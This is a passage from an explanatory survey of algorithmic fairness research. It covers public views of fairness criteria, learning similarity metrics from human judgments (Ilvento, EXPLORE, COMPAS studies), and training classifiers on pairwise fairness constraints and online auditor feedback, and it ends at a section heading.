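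Among parents, 81% thought the algorithm was fairer than a weighted lottery, and 61% thought it was fairer than a simple rule. Smaller majorities thought it was fairer than a counselor's judgment (54%) or requests from parents (56%). These majorities are narrow, but they still contrast with the bail survey, where people preferred human judges. Part of the difference may be that tutoring is a benefit and jail is a punishment.

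The lottery received a low rating even though a lottery among all applicants satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Parents objected that a lottery could miss a student who really needed help. Most thought that even a lottery weighted by need did not distinguish well enough between students.

Parents disagreed more about whose knowledge should count. Among those with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with a high school education or less. The figures were 62% for liberals and 32% for conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had expected that less advantaged parents would distrust requests, since schools tend to respond more to advantaged families. Instead, these parents valued what a parent or counselor knows about a child, while others preferred an impersonal method because it might reduce inequality.

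Parents then learned that the algorithm had wrongly rated students who moved often, many of them from poorer families, as having little need, and had never recommended a tutor for them. Most parents who had first called the algorithm fairer now opposed using it, and opposition was strongest among those with low incomes or less education. The survey can't show exactly how much of the shift this news caused, because every parent read it and the question had also changed from which method was fairer to which one the district should use. Still, the parents' objection fits equal opportunity well, since the algorithm's true positive rate for students who moved often was zero.

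### Outcomes and process

These demands differ in what someone would have to examine to check them.

| Demand | Concerns | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people have the same chance in every group | Outcomes | Decisions, true outcomes and group membership |
| The share flagged in each group matches the share at risk | Outcomes | The same |
| Few qualified people are refused | Outcomes | Decisions and true outcomes |
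| Changing only a person's gender never changes the decision | Process | A way to rerun the model on altered data |
| The model ignores gender and gives credit history the most weight | Process | The model's inputs and weights |
| Someone who knows the child has a say | Process | Who decides, and what they know |
| Staff find out why a gap exists | Process | What people do after they see the gap |

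A formula that uses only outcomes cannot express people's demands about process, because two procedures can produce identical decisions for different reasons, as the two employers did. A bank can use other formulas to check whether some of these demands are met, but only if it can inspect the model. A regulator who sees only the bank's decisions cannot check any of them.

Demands about process can also conflict with demands about outcomes. In the Broward County data, equalizing false positive rates required a different cutoff for each race, which a court that ignored race could not apply. One of the 18 people who wrote their own criteria wanted demographic parity for gender and also wanted gender to have no effect on anyone's rating. If women in the data have lower savings on average and higher savings improve a person's rating, a bank that ignores gender will usually give a good rating to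 a smaller share of women than men. The bank could correct this by treating men and women differently, but that would violate the person's second demand.

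## How can a measure of similarity be learned from human judgments?

Checking individual fairness requires a similarity metric, which the definition doesn't supply. Few people could write a formula for the distance between two job applicants, but many could say which two of three applicants are most alike. With enough of these answers, a computer can estimate the distances, a process called metric learning.

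### Comparisons with a representative person

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter," someone who knows the field, answers honestly and has no explicit biases. The arbiter must recognize similarity but doesn't have to explain it. The main results also assume that there is only one arbiter or that all arbiters agree, and that an arbiter's answers don't change over time and are consistent with each other.

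The person judging similarity answers two kinds of questions: comparisons, such as whether applicant a is closer to b or to c, and numerical questions, where the answer is a distance such as 0.35. Ilvento expects numerical questions to be much harder, because people rarely put numbers on similarity and must keep each new number consistent with the earlier ones. The method therefore uses as few numerical questions as possible.

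It also doesn't try to recover the exact distances. Individual fairness limits how differently two people may fare, so an employer who uses distances that are too small still satisfies the definition. One way to get a safe underestimate is to choose a representative applicant, r, and consider only distances from r. If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.7 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.5 apart. This follows from the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

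|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose there are eight other applicants and the employer accepts an error α of 0.1. The procedure has four steps:

1. The arbiter answers comparisons such as "is r closer to A or to B?" until a computer can list the applicants by their distance from r.
2. She gives the numerical distance from r of the first and last applicants on the list.
3. If these distances differ by more than α, the computer splits the list in half and repeats step 2 for each half.
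4. Otherwise, it assigns the first applicant's distance to everyone on that part of the list.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance from r | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Arbiter gives a number | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Assigned distance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The arbiter gives four numbers instead of eight. The estimated distance between any two applicants is the difference between their assigned distances, so D and E are 0.55 apart. Without the rounding, the estimate would have been 0.46. Ilvento proves that an estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than α, so the employer can prevent overestimates by subtracting α from every estimate.

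For N people, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N log N. With 1,000 people, the arbiter would make about 9,000. According to the theorem, the number of numerical questions grows with 1/α or log N, whichever is larger. However, the proof treats α as fixed. If the people form clusters with wide gaps between them, the computer has to search for each gap separately, and the number of questions can approach 1/α *times* log N. With 1,000 people and an α of 0.1, this worst case requires roughly 100 numerical questions, still far fewer than one per person.

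The guarantee doesn't prevent estimates from being much too small. A and D have an estimated distance of 0, but they could be up to 0.19 apart if they differ from r in opposite ways. The employer would still have to give them the same chance. In the extreme case, a distance of zero between everyone satisfies the guarantee, and the employer would have to treat all applicants alike. Estimates can also reverse the arbiter's comparisons, so that a seems closer to c when she said it was closer to b.

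Using several representatives helps because the computer can keep the largest estimate for each pair. The estimate for a pair falls short by at most twice the distance from the representative to the nearer of the two people. A random set of representatives therefore works well if most people have close neighbors.

To cover new applicants, Ilvento assumes that a computer can learn to predict whether someone is within a given distance of a representative. Another version of the procedure lets the arbiter declare a comparison too close to call and make small numerical errors, but its estimates are less precise. Ilvento proved these results as theorems and did not test the procedure on people.

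### The Mahalanobis distance

Ilvento assumes no particular formula for the metric. Most of the other methods assume a *Mahalanobis distance*, which reduces the problem to estimating a table of weights:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)]

Here x and y are two people's features written as lists of numbers, and M is a square table with a weight for each feature and each pair of features. If the weights for pairs are zero, the formula gives the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature, each multiplied by that feature's weight.

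Suppose the weights are 0.04 for prior convictions, 0.0004 for age in years and 0 for race. The table compares three white defendants with a Black defendant who is 30 and has three convictions.

| White defendant | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30, three convictions | 0 | 0 |
| Age 30, five convictions | 0.04 × 2² = 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Age 40, five convictions | 0.16 + 0.0004 × 10² = 0.20 | 0.45 |

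The first white defendant differs from the Black defendant only in race, which has zero weight. The distance between them is therefore zero, and individual fairness requires a court to give both the same chance of release. The second white defendant's chance may differ from the Black defendant's by up to 40 percentage points.

A weight for a pair of features makes the effect of a difference in one feature depend on the difference in the other. If the weight for convictions and age together is −0.002, the formula adds 2 × (−0.002) × 2 × 10 = −0.08 to the last squared distance, and the distance falls to 0.35. For a 20-year-old with five convictions, the same term is +0.08 and the distance is 0.53. So two extra convictions count for less if the person has had ten more years to acquire them.

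The formula can't represent every standard. For example, it can't represent the view that the first conviction matters most, because the difference between no convictions and two counts the same as the difference between ten and twelve unless someone rescales the feature first.

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate M from comparisons alone and allow for mistakes. In their model, the arbiter is more likely to answer correctly when the two distances differ more. If b's squared distance from a exceeds c's by 1, she has a 73% chance of saying that c is closer. They prove that the estimate approaches the true M as the number of people grows.

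Their experiments used simulated answers generated from a randomly chosen M, so they show that the method can recover a Mahalanobis distance when one exists, but not that people's judgments follow one. The method may also need too many answers. For a set of 120 invented people, the simulation supplied about 840,000 answers, which would take an arbiter nearly 1,200 hours at five seconds each. Fewer might be enough, but the experiments don't show how many are needed.

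### FACE and EXPLORE

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) estimates M from items that someone has already marked as comparable, meaning that they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Its methods work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or people.

| | FACE | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Groups of comparable items | Pairs, each labeled comparable or not |
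| What it estimates | The directions in which the members of a group differ most | All the weights in M |
| Resulting metric | Zero weight for those directions, equal weight for all others | The weights that make the labels most probable |
| When to use it | The groups are accurate and consistent | The labels are noisy or people disagree |

FACE stands for Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings. Suppose a program that screens résumés should treat all first names alike. The differences between names are then irrelevant, so FACE finds the main directions in which names differ and gives those directions zero weight when comparing any words. If items that should be treated alike also differ in relevant ways, FACE may discard those differences too.

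EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression) assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^(d²)), where d is the distance between the two items. The probability is 100% when d is zero, 54% when d² is 1, and about 9% when d² is 3. EXPLORE then searches for the M that best fits the labels.

The first experiment tested whether the learned metrics remove prejudiced associations between words. For FACE, the researchers used 1,200 popular baby names as a single comparable group. For EXPLORE, they treated 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as incomparable. The table shows the strength, in standard deviations, of four of the ten associations they tested. An asterisk means the association was no longer statistically significant.

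| Association | Ordinary distance | EXPLORE | FACE (50 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Male or female names with career or family | 1.69 | 0.25* | 0.53* |
| Math or arts with male or female terms | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| Young or old people's names with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.00 | 0.60* | 1.16 |

Both methods preserved the three harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness. Each method made five of the seven unfair associations statistically insignificant, while two earlier methods for removing bias left all seven significant. But a statistically insignificant association can still be sizable, like the 0.60 for EXPLORE, and FACE slightly strengthened the association with age.

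In the second experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used EXPLORE to train a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Changing a person's race and gender left the prediction the same about 99% of the time, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary model. Accuracy, averaged over the two income groups, was about 79%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary model. A model trained with an earlier, hand-built metric did nearly as well on both measures.

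These experiments took their similarity labels from lists of names and words and, in the second experiment, from income, rather than from new human judgments. The researchers counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. A woman whose employer pays her less than an equally qualified man may therefore count as incomparable to him, and the metric would treat the effect of pay discrimination as a relevant difference.

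### Risk ratings of 200 defendants

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, used people's ratings of individuals rather than their judgments of how similar two individuals are. They reasoned that institutions already have plenty of such ratings but few comparisons between individuals. Twenty Americans who had served on a jury rated the same 200 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data, from 1 to 5, on how likely each was to commit another crime within two years. They also said whether each defendant should get bail.

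The researchers treated defendants with equal ratings as similar and compared three algorithms for learning a Mahalanobis distance. Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN) and Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering (MMC) place defendants with equal ratings close together but do not use the order of the ratings, so a 4 is as different from a 5 as from a 1. Least Squared-residual Metric Learning (LSML) uses the order, for example by placing a defendant rated 2 closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5.

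The researchers trained each algorithm on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, repeating this ten times with different splits. They compared the learned metrics with ordinary distance, which weights every feature equally, and with a distance that only corrects for correlations between features. The learned metrics were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest defendants, but significantly better at ordering the distances in comparisons like the one between ratings of 2, 3 and 5.

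The researchers also ran LSML on the COMPAS tool's own 1-to-10 scores. The table shows how often each distance was wrong about a comparison as the minimum difference in score increased. Guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Score difference setting | Ordinary distance | Best learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% |
| 4 | 35% | 30% |
| 6 | 31% | 29% |

The margin is only 2 to 5 percentage points, similar to the variation between repetitions, though Wang and colleagues call it large. Disagreement between raters can't explain the errors, because all the scores came from one tool. More likely causes are missing features, too little data or the wrong formula. The same problems could explain a poor fit to human ratings, so the modest improvement doesn't show whether people have a common metric. A better test would fit a separate metric to each participant and check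 whether it predicts that person's new answers better than a metric fitted to everyone.

Ratings of risk may also be the wrong data. Participants predicted what a defendant would do, and their bail decisions matched what happened only 62.4% of the time. A metric that reproduces such ratings also reproduces their mistakes. Two defendants with the same rating may be risky for different reasons, and a person might think it fair to use only one of those reasons.

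Participants who rated a defendant's risk the same way could still disagree about bail. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5% of such defendants and others to none. A metric based on risk ratings leaves out this disagreement about how much risk justifies jail.

### Asking directly who is similar

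In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asked ten annotators whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly. The annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. The profiles showed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although a heading identified the population. Shah fitted a separate Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers for each population.

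The annotators agreed moderately with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.549 for pairs of Black defendants and 0.512 for pairs of white defendants. If about half of the answers were "similar," two annotators gave the same answer roughly three times in four. The annotators therefore shared much of their standard, but the majority vote discards their remaining disagreement, because a pair that six of the ten called similar counts the same as one that all ten called similar.

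In a second study, 30 Black respondents judged pairs of Black defendants and 30 white respondents judged pairs of white defendants. Each respondent saw 200 pairs that were similar according to the fitted metric and said whether the difference between the two defendants' risk scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a difference of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the typical white respondent, that difference was 0.063. Shah concludes that these figures don't establish that the groups differ. Even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret, because they judged different defendants.

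The annotators also never compared a Black defendant with a white one, which is the comparison at the center of the COMPAS dispute. The two metrics therefore place no limit on how differently a court may treat Black and white defendants. Shah points out that a model could give every member of one population a score of 0 and every member of the other a score of 1 without violating either metric.

A model can also satisfy the standards just by moving its scores closer together. In a test with slightly different features, Shah moved every score nine tenths of the way toward 0.5. This removed all the observed violations but changed no decisions at a cutoff of 0.5, so it would not have helped someone who cares about the decisions rather than the scores.

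### What if the arbiter is inconsistent or biased?

Ilvento's guarantee depends on consistent answers. Suppose an arbiter judges that r and x are 0.1 apart, x and y are 0.1 apart, and r and y are 0.5 apart. These judgments break the triangle inequality, since the distance from r to y through x is only 0.2. The procedure would never ask about x and y directly, so it would estimate their distance as 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and let an employer treat them very differently, although the arbiter considers them nearly alike. Allowing for small errors doesn't fix an inconsistency this large.

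The requirement that the arbiter have no explicit biases also does not exclude implicit ones. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, warns that a learned metric may encode them. If an arbiter unconsciously sees two men with similar records as less alike when one is Black, the metric will record the difference as relevant and permit unequal treatment. Collecting more answers from her would only make the metric reproduce her bias more accurately.

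Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive trait should affect a judgment. If they say no, other arbiters judge the same case with the trait hidden or changed, and a different judgment suggests bias. The check is sensible, but an arbiter may still infer a hidden trait such as race from an address or a school. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

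Fleisher also objects that individual fairness requires prior moral judgments and therefore can't define fairness, but still considers it useful as one tool among several for reducing bias. A learned metric applies somebody's moral judgments to new cases, but it doesn't give an independent reason to accept them.

### Does everyone share one metric?

Ilvento acknowledges that arbiters will disagree in practice. When disagreements are small, one option is to use the smallest distance any arbiter gives for each pair of people. This protects people whom at least one arbiter considers alike. But each added arbiter can only shrink the distances, and with many arbiters an employer might have to treat nearly everyone the same. Ilvento recommends discussion for large disagreements. Mukherjee and colleagues hope instead to capture what people agree on, so that a metric can at least correct the biases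 everyone recognizes.

People may not agree enough about who is similar for a measure to be learned from their judgments. In the child welfare interviews, all 12 participants agreed on only one of 14 pairs. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct" and criticizes Dwork and colleagues for suggesting that society could agree on the best available metric. Fleisher argues that for many tasks no metric is possible, because the relevant values can't be measured on one scale. For example, an admissions officer might be unable to say how many points on a test equal a year spent caring for a sick parent.

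Even one person's similarity metric may depend on the task. *Effort-aware Fairness* describes an experiment in which 149 people compared pairs of defendants or households. They saw four years of arrests or income and rated the difference in trend, the difference in total and the overall difference.

| Correlation with the overall difference | Arrests | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in trend | 0.71 | 0.79 |
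| Difference in total | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A metric that includes only the total number of arrests would miss the trend, which mattered most to these participants. They gave less weight to the trend for arrests than for income, so a metric learned for one decision may not suit another. However, participants rated the trend and the total just before the overall difference, which may have made them rely more on the trend.

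### Direction

A distance is the same in both directions, so it limits how much two people's treatment may differ but not which of them may fare better. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people care which of the two fares better. Its 234 participants saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland whom a similarity function rated as highly similar. In each pair, a model had labeled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk.

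If the similarity function is right, individual fairness implies that these labels are unfair, yet participants called them fair 54% to 58% of the time. Showing the defendants' race, sex or age made no significant difference. In their comments, participants mostly disregarded race and sex but often used age. For example, they argued that a younger person could fairly get a higher risk label.

Nguyen and colleagues count each "fair" answer as evidence against the similarity function. But participants may have answered "fair" because they agreed with which defendant got the higher risk label. In one pair, both defendants had 15 arrests, but the low-risk one had one conviction and the high-risk one had two. Someone could consider these defendants very similar, accept a higher risk label for the one with more convictions, and object strongly if the labels were reversed. A similarity metric can't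 represent this view, because reversing the labels changes neither the distance between the defendants nor the difference in their treatment.

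## How can a classifier be trained on pairwise judgments without a measure of similarity?

A person can say that a court should treat a defendant with one conviction at least as well as a defendant with two, without measuring how similar they are. This judgment allows a higher risk label for the defendant with two convictions, but not the reverse. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, train a classifier directly on such judgments. Judging pairs of individuals also requires less arithmetic than judging groups, which is one reason the experiment in *Effort-aware Fairness* used pairs.

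### From answers to constraints

For each pair of people, A and B, a panel member chooses one of four answers: A should do at least as well as B, B should do at least as well as A, both of these (so the two get equal treatment), or neither. Her answers don't have to be consistent with each other or with anyone else's.

The answers are purely relative, since nobody says that A should get a loan. Jung and colleagues illustrate the difference between relative and absolute judgments with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He reportedly said the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else.

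Let P(i) be person i's chance of a favorable decision, and let w(i, j) be the share of the panel that wants j to do at least as well as i. The program looks for the classifier with the fewest mistakes that satisfies two conditions:

P(i) − P(j) ≤ s(i, j) + γ for every pair

Σ w(i, j) × s(i, j) / m ≤ η

Here γ is the allowance for every pair, and the slack s(i, j) is the amount by which a pair may exceed it. The second condition limits the average slack over the m pairs the panel considered, giving more weight to a pair if more of the panel asked for the constraint. If γ and η are both zero, every constraint must hold exactly.

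Suppose three people apply to a bank for a loan. Maya would repay it, but Leo and Ruth would not. The only panel member, who doesn't know this, thinks Leo should do at least as well as Maya, and Ruth at least as well as Leo.

| Constraints | Maya's chance | Leo's chance | Ruth's chance | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ruth at least as well as Leo | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
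| Leo at least as well as Maya | 0% (or 100%) | 0% (or 100%) | 0% | 1 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Both, with γ = 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 |

The constraint about Ruth causes no mistakes by itself because the bank rejects both her and Leo anyway. The constraint about Leo forces one mistake, since the bank must either reject Maya or approve Leo. Under both constraints, approving Maya would mean approving all three and making two mistakes, so the bank rejects everyone and makes only one. The panel member never asked the bank to reject Maya and may dislike that result.

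The allowance γ relaxes the constraint on every pair by the same amount, while the program can divide the budget η unevenly among pairs to prevent the most mistakes. Three people form six ordered pairs, so if γ is zero and η is 0.05, the total slack is 0.3. The program uses all of it for Maya, whose chance rises to 30%. If only half of a larger panel had wanted Leo to do as well as Maya, the same budget would have raised her chance to 60%.

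The constraints limit people's chances of receiving a decision rather than the decisions themselves, so two people with the same 50% chance can still receive different decisions. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than what the panel asked for.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Jung and colleagues find the classifier through a repeated game between two parts of the program, an "auditor" and a "learner". In each round, the auditor sets a penalty for violating each constraint, and the learner picks the classifier with the lowest total penalty for mistakes and violations. The auditor then raises the penalty for any constraint that the classifier violated by more than the allowance and lowers the others. Another penalty enforces the budget η in the same way.

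In the bank example with γ = 0.3, the penalties for gaps start low, so the learner approves only Maya. The auditor then raises the penalty for the gap between her and Leo. Once this penalty exceeds the penalty for one mistake, the learner rejects everyone, the gap penalty falls, and the learner approves Maya again. Over many rounds, it approves her about 30% of the time. The final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds, so Maya's chance of approval is about 30%.

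The auditor must set the penalties before it sees the learner's next classifier, so it follows a rule with low *regret*, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best fixed penalties would have done in hindsight. If the learner always chooses its best reply, the average of all the rounds approaches a solution to the original problem.

Jung and colleagues prove that the error rate comes within 2ν of the lowest possible, where ν is a precision that the user chooses. The proof assumes that the learner can solve an ordinary classification problem perfectly in each round, but in practice this step requires a heuristic. With 5,829 people, the guarantee requires about 49 million rounds to bring the error rate within 2 percentage points of the best and the violations within 10 points of their limits. In their experiment, 1,000 rounds were enough.

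A second theorem covers pairs that the panel never judged. If the people and the pairs are random samples, the average violation beyond γ in the population will be close to the average in the sample. A simple classifier can't treat only the sampled pairs better, so its treatment of them extends to similar people. The theorem only concerns the average, so the violation may still be large for particular pairs.

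The theorem also guarantees little unless the samples are huge. For a linear rule with nine features, the formula requires about 300 million people and 8 million pairs to guarantee that the two averages differ by less than 0.2. Such formulas allow for the worst case, and the difference in real samples is usually much smaller. The experiment can't show how much smaller, because Jung and colleagues measured its results on the training data.

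### 43 students and the COMPAS data

Forty-three undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and type of charge, but not whether the person had reoffended. For each pair, they said whether the algorithm should treat the two equally. The experiment therefore didn't test judgments with a direction, which are the method's main advantage over a similarity metric.

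The program trained classifiers on each student's constraints with γ ranging from 0 to 1. Without constraints, the error rate was 32%. With constraints, the highest error rate was 50%. Giving every defendant the same label satisfies all the constraints and is wrong only 46% of the time, so the heuristic evidently failed to find the best classifier in the hardest cases.

Plotting the error rate against γ shows how much a student's constraints reduce accuracy. For some students the plot was almost a straight line, so halving the permitted gap from 1 to 0.5 caused half of the total increase in errors. For others, the program could remove most of the unfairness with only a few more errors.

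At γ = 0.3, the number of constraints a student chose had a correlation of 0.69 with the error rate, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the error rate. Among students with about 16 constraints, the error rate still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Jung and colleagues expected the constraints that raise the error rate to be those that pair a defendant who reoffended with one who didn't, but the number of these constraints had a weaker correlation with the error rate, 0.49.

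Jung and colleagues see great variability in the students' conceptions of fairness, but the experiment can't show that any two students disagreed. The data contain about 17 million possible pairs and the students judged 2,150, so probably no two students judged the same pair. Some students' constraints may have raised the classifier's error more only because those students happened to see harder pairs.

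When Jung and colleagues combined all 1,432 constraints, the program could match the unconstrained error rate of 32% while violating the constraints by about 25% on average. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. It also means that a classifier trained without input from the students would satisfy about three quarters of their constraints.

Stricter enforcement tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but it narrowed the gaps between other pairs of racial groups much less. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS policy from these results, because the students were not people the tool affects.

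### The fairness graph

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) use pairwise judgments to change the data instead of constraining the classifier. They build a *fairness graph*, a network that links pairs of equally deserving people. The links have no direction, so they can express that two people should be treated equally, but not that one should be treated at least as well as the other.

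The links can come from direct judgments about pairs or from ratings, by linking any two people who have the same rating. When groups are hard to compare, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking people within each group and linking those at the same level. For example, researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter could rank each field separately and link the top tenth of one to the top tenth of the other.

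The program then replaces each person's data with a shorter list of numbers, z, which it chooses to minimize

(1 − c) × Σ W(i, j) ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + c × Σ F(i, j) ‖z(i) − z(j)‖²

The expression ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² is the squared distance between two people's new numbers. W(i, j) is high for people with very similar original data and zero for people who aren't near neighbors. F(i, j) is 1 if the graph links the two and 0 otherwise. The first sum keeps people with similar data close together, the second does the same for equally deserving people, and c sets the balance between the two sums. An extra condition prevents the program from giving everyone the same numbers.

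Each new number is a weighted sum of the original features, so the program can calculate it for people nobody has judged. Any ordinary classifier can then use the new numbers. Lahoti and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Data | Source of the links | Accuracy | Gaps between groups in error rates and positive predictions |
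|---|---|---|---|
| Invented graduate school applicants | A simulated judge | Better than with the original data | Nearly closed |
| 1,993 US neighborhoods, violent or not | Residents' ratings of crime and safety | Worse than with the original data | Nearly closed |
| 8,803 people in the COMPAS data | COMPAS scores, ranked separately for Black defendants and others | Similar to other methods that transform the data | Nearly closed |

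Only the neighborhood data include judgments by lay people, who rated places rather than people. For COMPAS, the links came from the disputed tool's own scores. They connect the tenth of Black defendants scored as riskiest with the tenth of other defendants scored as riskiest, whatever the actual risk in each group. A classifier that treats linked people alike will flag about the same share of each group. The graph therefore nearly guarantees demographic parity, which makes the result weak evidence of what people consider fair.

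Closing both kinds of gap also limits how well a classifier can distinguish positive from negative cases when base rates differ. When two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their rates of positive predictions differ by the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. If the true positive rate is 30 points above the false positive rate, the gap in positive predictions is only about 4 points in the COMPAS data, where the base rates are 41% and 55%, but about 15 points for the neighborhoods, where they are 35% and 86%. A classifier that nearly closes both gaps for the neighborhoods therefore can't be very good at distinguishing violent ones from safe ones.

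The method needs few judgments. For the invented applicants, judgments on 0.17% of the pairs gave nearly the best results. For the neighborhoods, Lahoti and colleagues measured consistency, which is 100% when linked neighborhoods always get the same prediction. Consistency was 59% with ratings for a tenth of the training data and 68% with all the ratings. But the researchers assumed that judges largely agree, and they expect the method to lose its advantage when judges don't.

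### An auditor who only objects

Other methods collect judgments while the classifier is in use. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes an auditor, a person who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't supply a metric. People arrive in rounds, for instance ten loan applicants at a time. The program assigns each a chance of approval, the auditor points out pairs whose chances differ too much, without saying how large the violation is, and the program adjusts.

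Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, demand much less of the auditor.

| | Gillen and colleagues | Bechavod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor reports in each round | Every violating pair | One violating pair, if there is one |
| Her standard | A Mahalanobis distance that never changes | Any distance that is the same in both directions, which may change between rounds |
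| Rounds with violations above a chosen size | A limited number, however long the program runs | At most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds |

The second method allows distances that break the triangle inequality, which would undermine Ilvento's procedure. Its weaker assumptions lead to a weaker guarantee. With 100 times as many rounds, the limit on violations is ten times higher, although violations become rarer as a share of all rounds.

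Bechavod and colleagues turn each complaint into invented training data. Suppose the program gives Maya an 80% chance and Leo a 40% chance, and the auditor objects. The program adds copies of Maya labeled as defaulting and an equal number of copies of Leo labeled as repaying. A standard learning method fitting these records will bring the two chances closer together. The number of copies of each person must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where k is the number of applicants in a round and ε is a margin of tolerance. With ten applicants and a margin of 0.1, the program adds 110 copies each of Maya and Leo, or 220 invented records, to the round's ten real ones.

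If applicants arrive at random from a fixed population, the average of the classifiers from all the rounds will also treat most unseen pairs fairly. But halving the margin of error in this guarantee takes about 16 times as many rounds.

In 2022, Bechavod and colleagues corrected an error in a proof and added an assumption. Their program minimizes mistakes and violations together, so if it is more accurate than any fair classifier, its accuracy can offset continued violations. The corrected guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen in rounds without complaints. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), Bechavod points out that a program that simply adds the two losses could therefore violate fairness in every round. His method adjusts the weight on fairness as it runs. Its limit on violations grows with the number of rounds to the power 3/4, so 100 times as many rounds allow about 32 times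 as many violations.

These guarantees only cover pairs of people in the same round. A bank that rejects Leo in March and approves a very similar applicant in April does not violate them. Gillen and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that a program should be allowed to improve on decisions it made before it had learned the auditor's standard.

A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) presents a method for this situation. In Bechavod's later version, the limit on violations grows with T^(5/6), where T is the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds the limit is about 46 times as high.

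### Could a person do the auditor's job?

The work on these online methods proves theorems but includes no trials with human auditors. In the closest recent experiment, by Nguyen and colleagues, the median participant took 18.5 minutes to complete a survey with 14 pairs of defendants. Ten loan applicants form 45 pairs, so at that pace an auditor would need about an hour per round. Having to report only one violation saves her little time when there are few, because she must check every pair before she can say there are none.

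Nguyen and colleagues also paid bonuses for judgments in line with common sense. The bonuses may have made participants more careful, but may also have led them to guess what others would say instead of giving their own view.

The online methods assume that each person applies a consistent limit to gaps in risk scores. The 12,000 answers in Shah's second COMPAS study could be used to test this assumption, but other researchers can't do so because the paper's materials include only aggregate results.

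### Contradictory and prejudiced judgments

The problem Jung and colleagues pose always has a solution, even when answers contradict each other, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies every constraint. But contradictory answers can make the classifier less accurate. If one panel member thinks Leo should do at least as well as Maya and another thinks the reverse, the two constraints together require treating Leo and Maya equally, which neither member asked for.

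The method can't distinguish prejudiced judgments from others. If a panel member always wants white defendants to do at least as well as Black defendants, the program will enforce her answers as it would anyone else's. The budget η doesn't help, because the program uses it to violate the constraints that reduce accuracy most. If biased policing has distorted the arrest records, a prejudiced constraint may fit the records and not reduce accuracy at all. A constraint meant to correct for the policing would conflict with the records, so the program might violate it first. The program can enforce a group definition of fairness, such as equal error rates, alongside the panel's constraints. This would limit the damage, but someone would have to choose the definition.

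When an auditor only reports violations, her prejudice can keep her from reporting one. If she sees two similar defendants as different because of their race, she won't object when the program treats them differently.

### Combining several auditors

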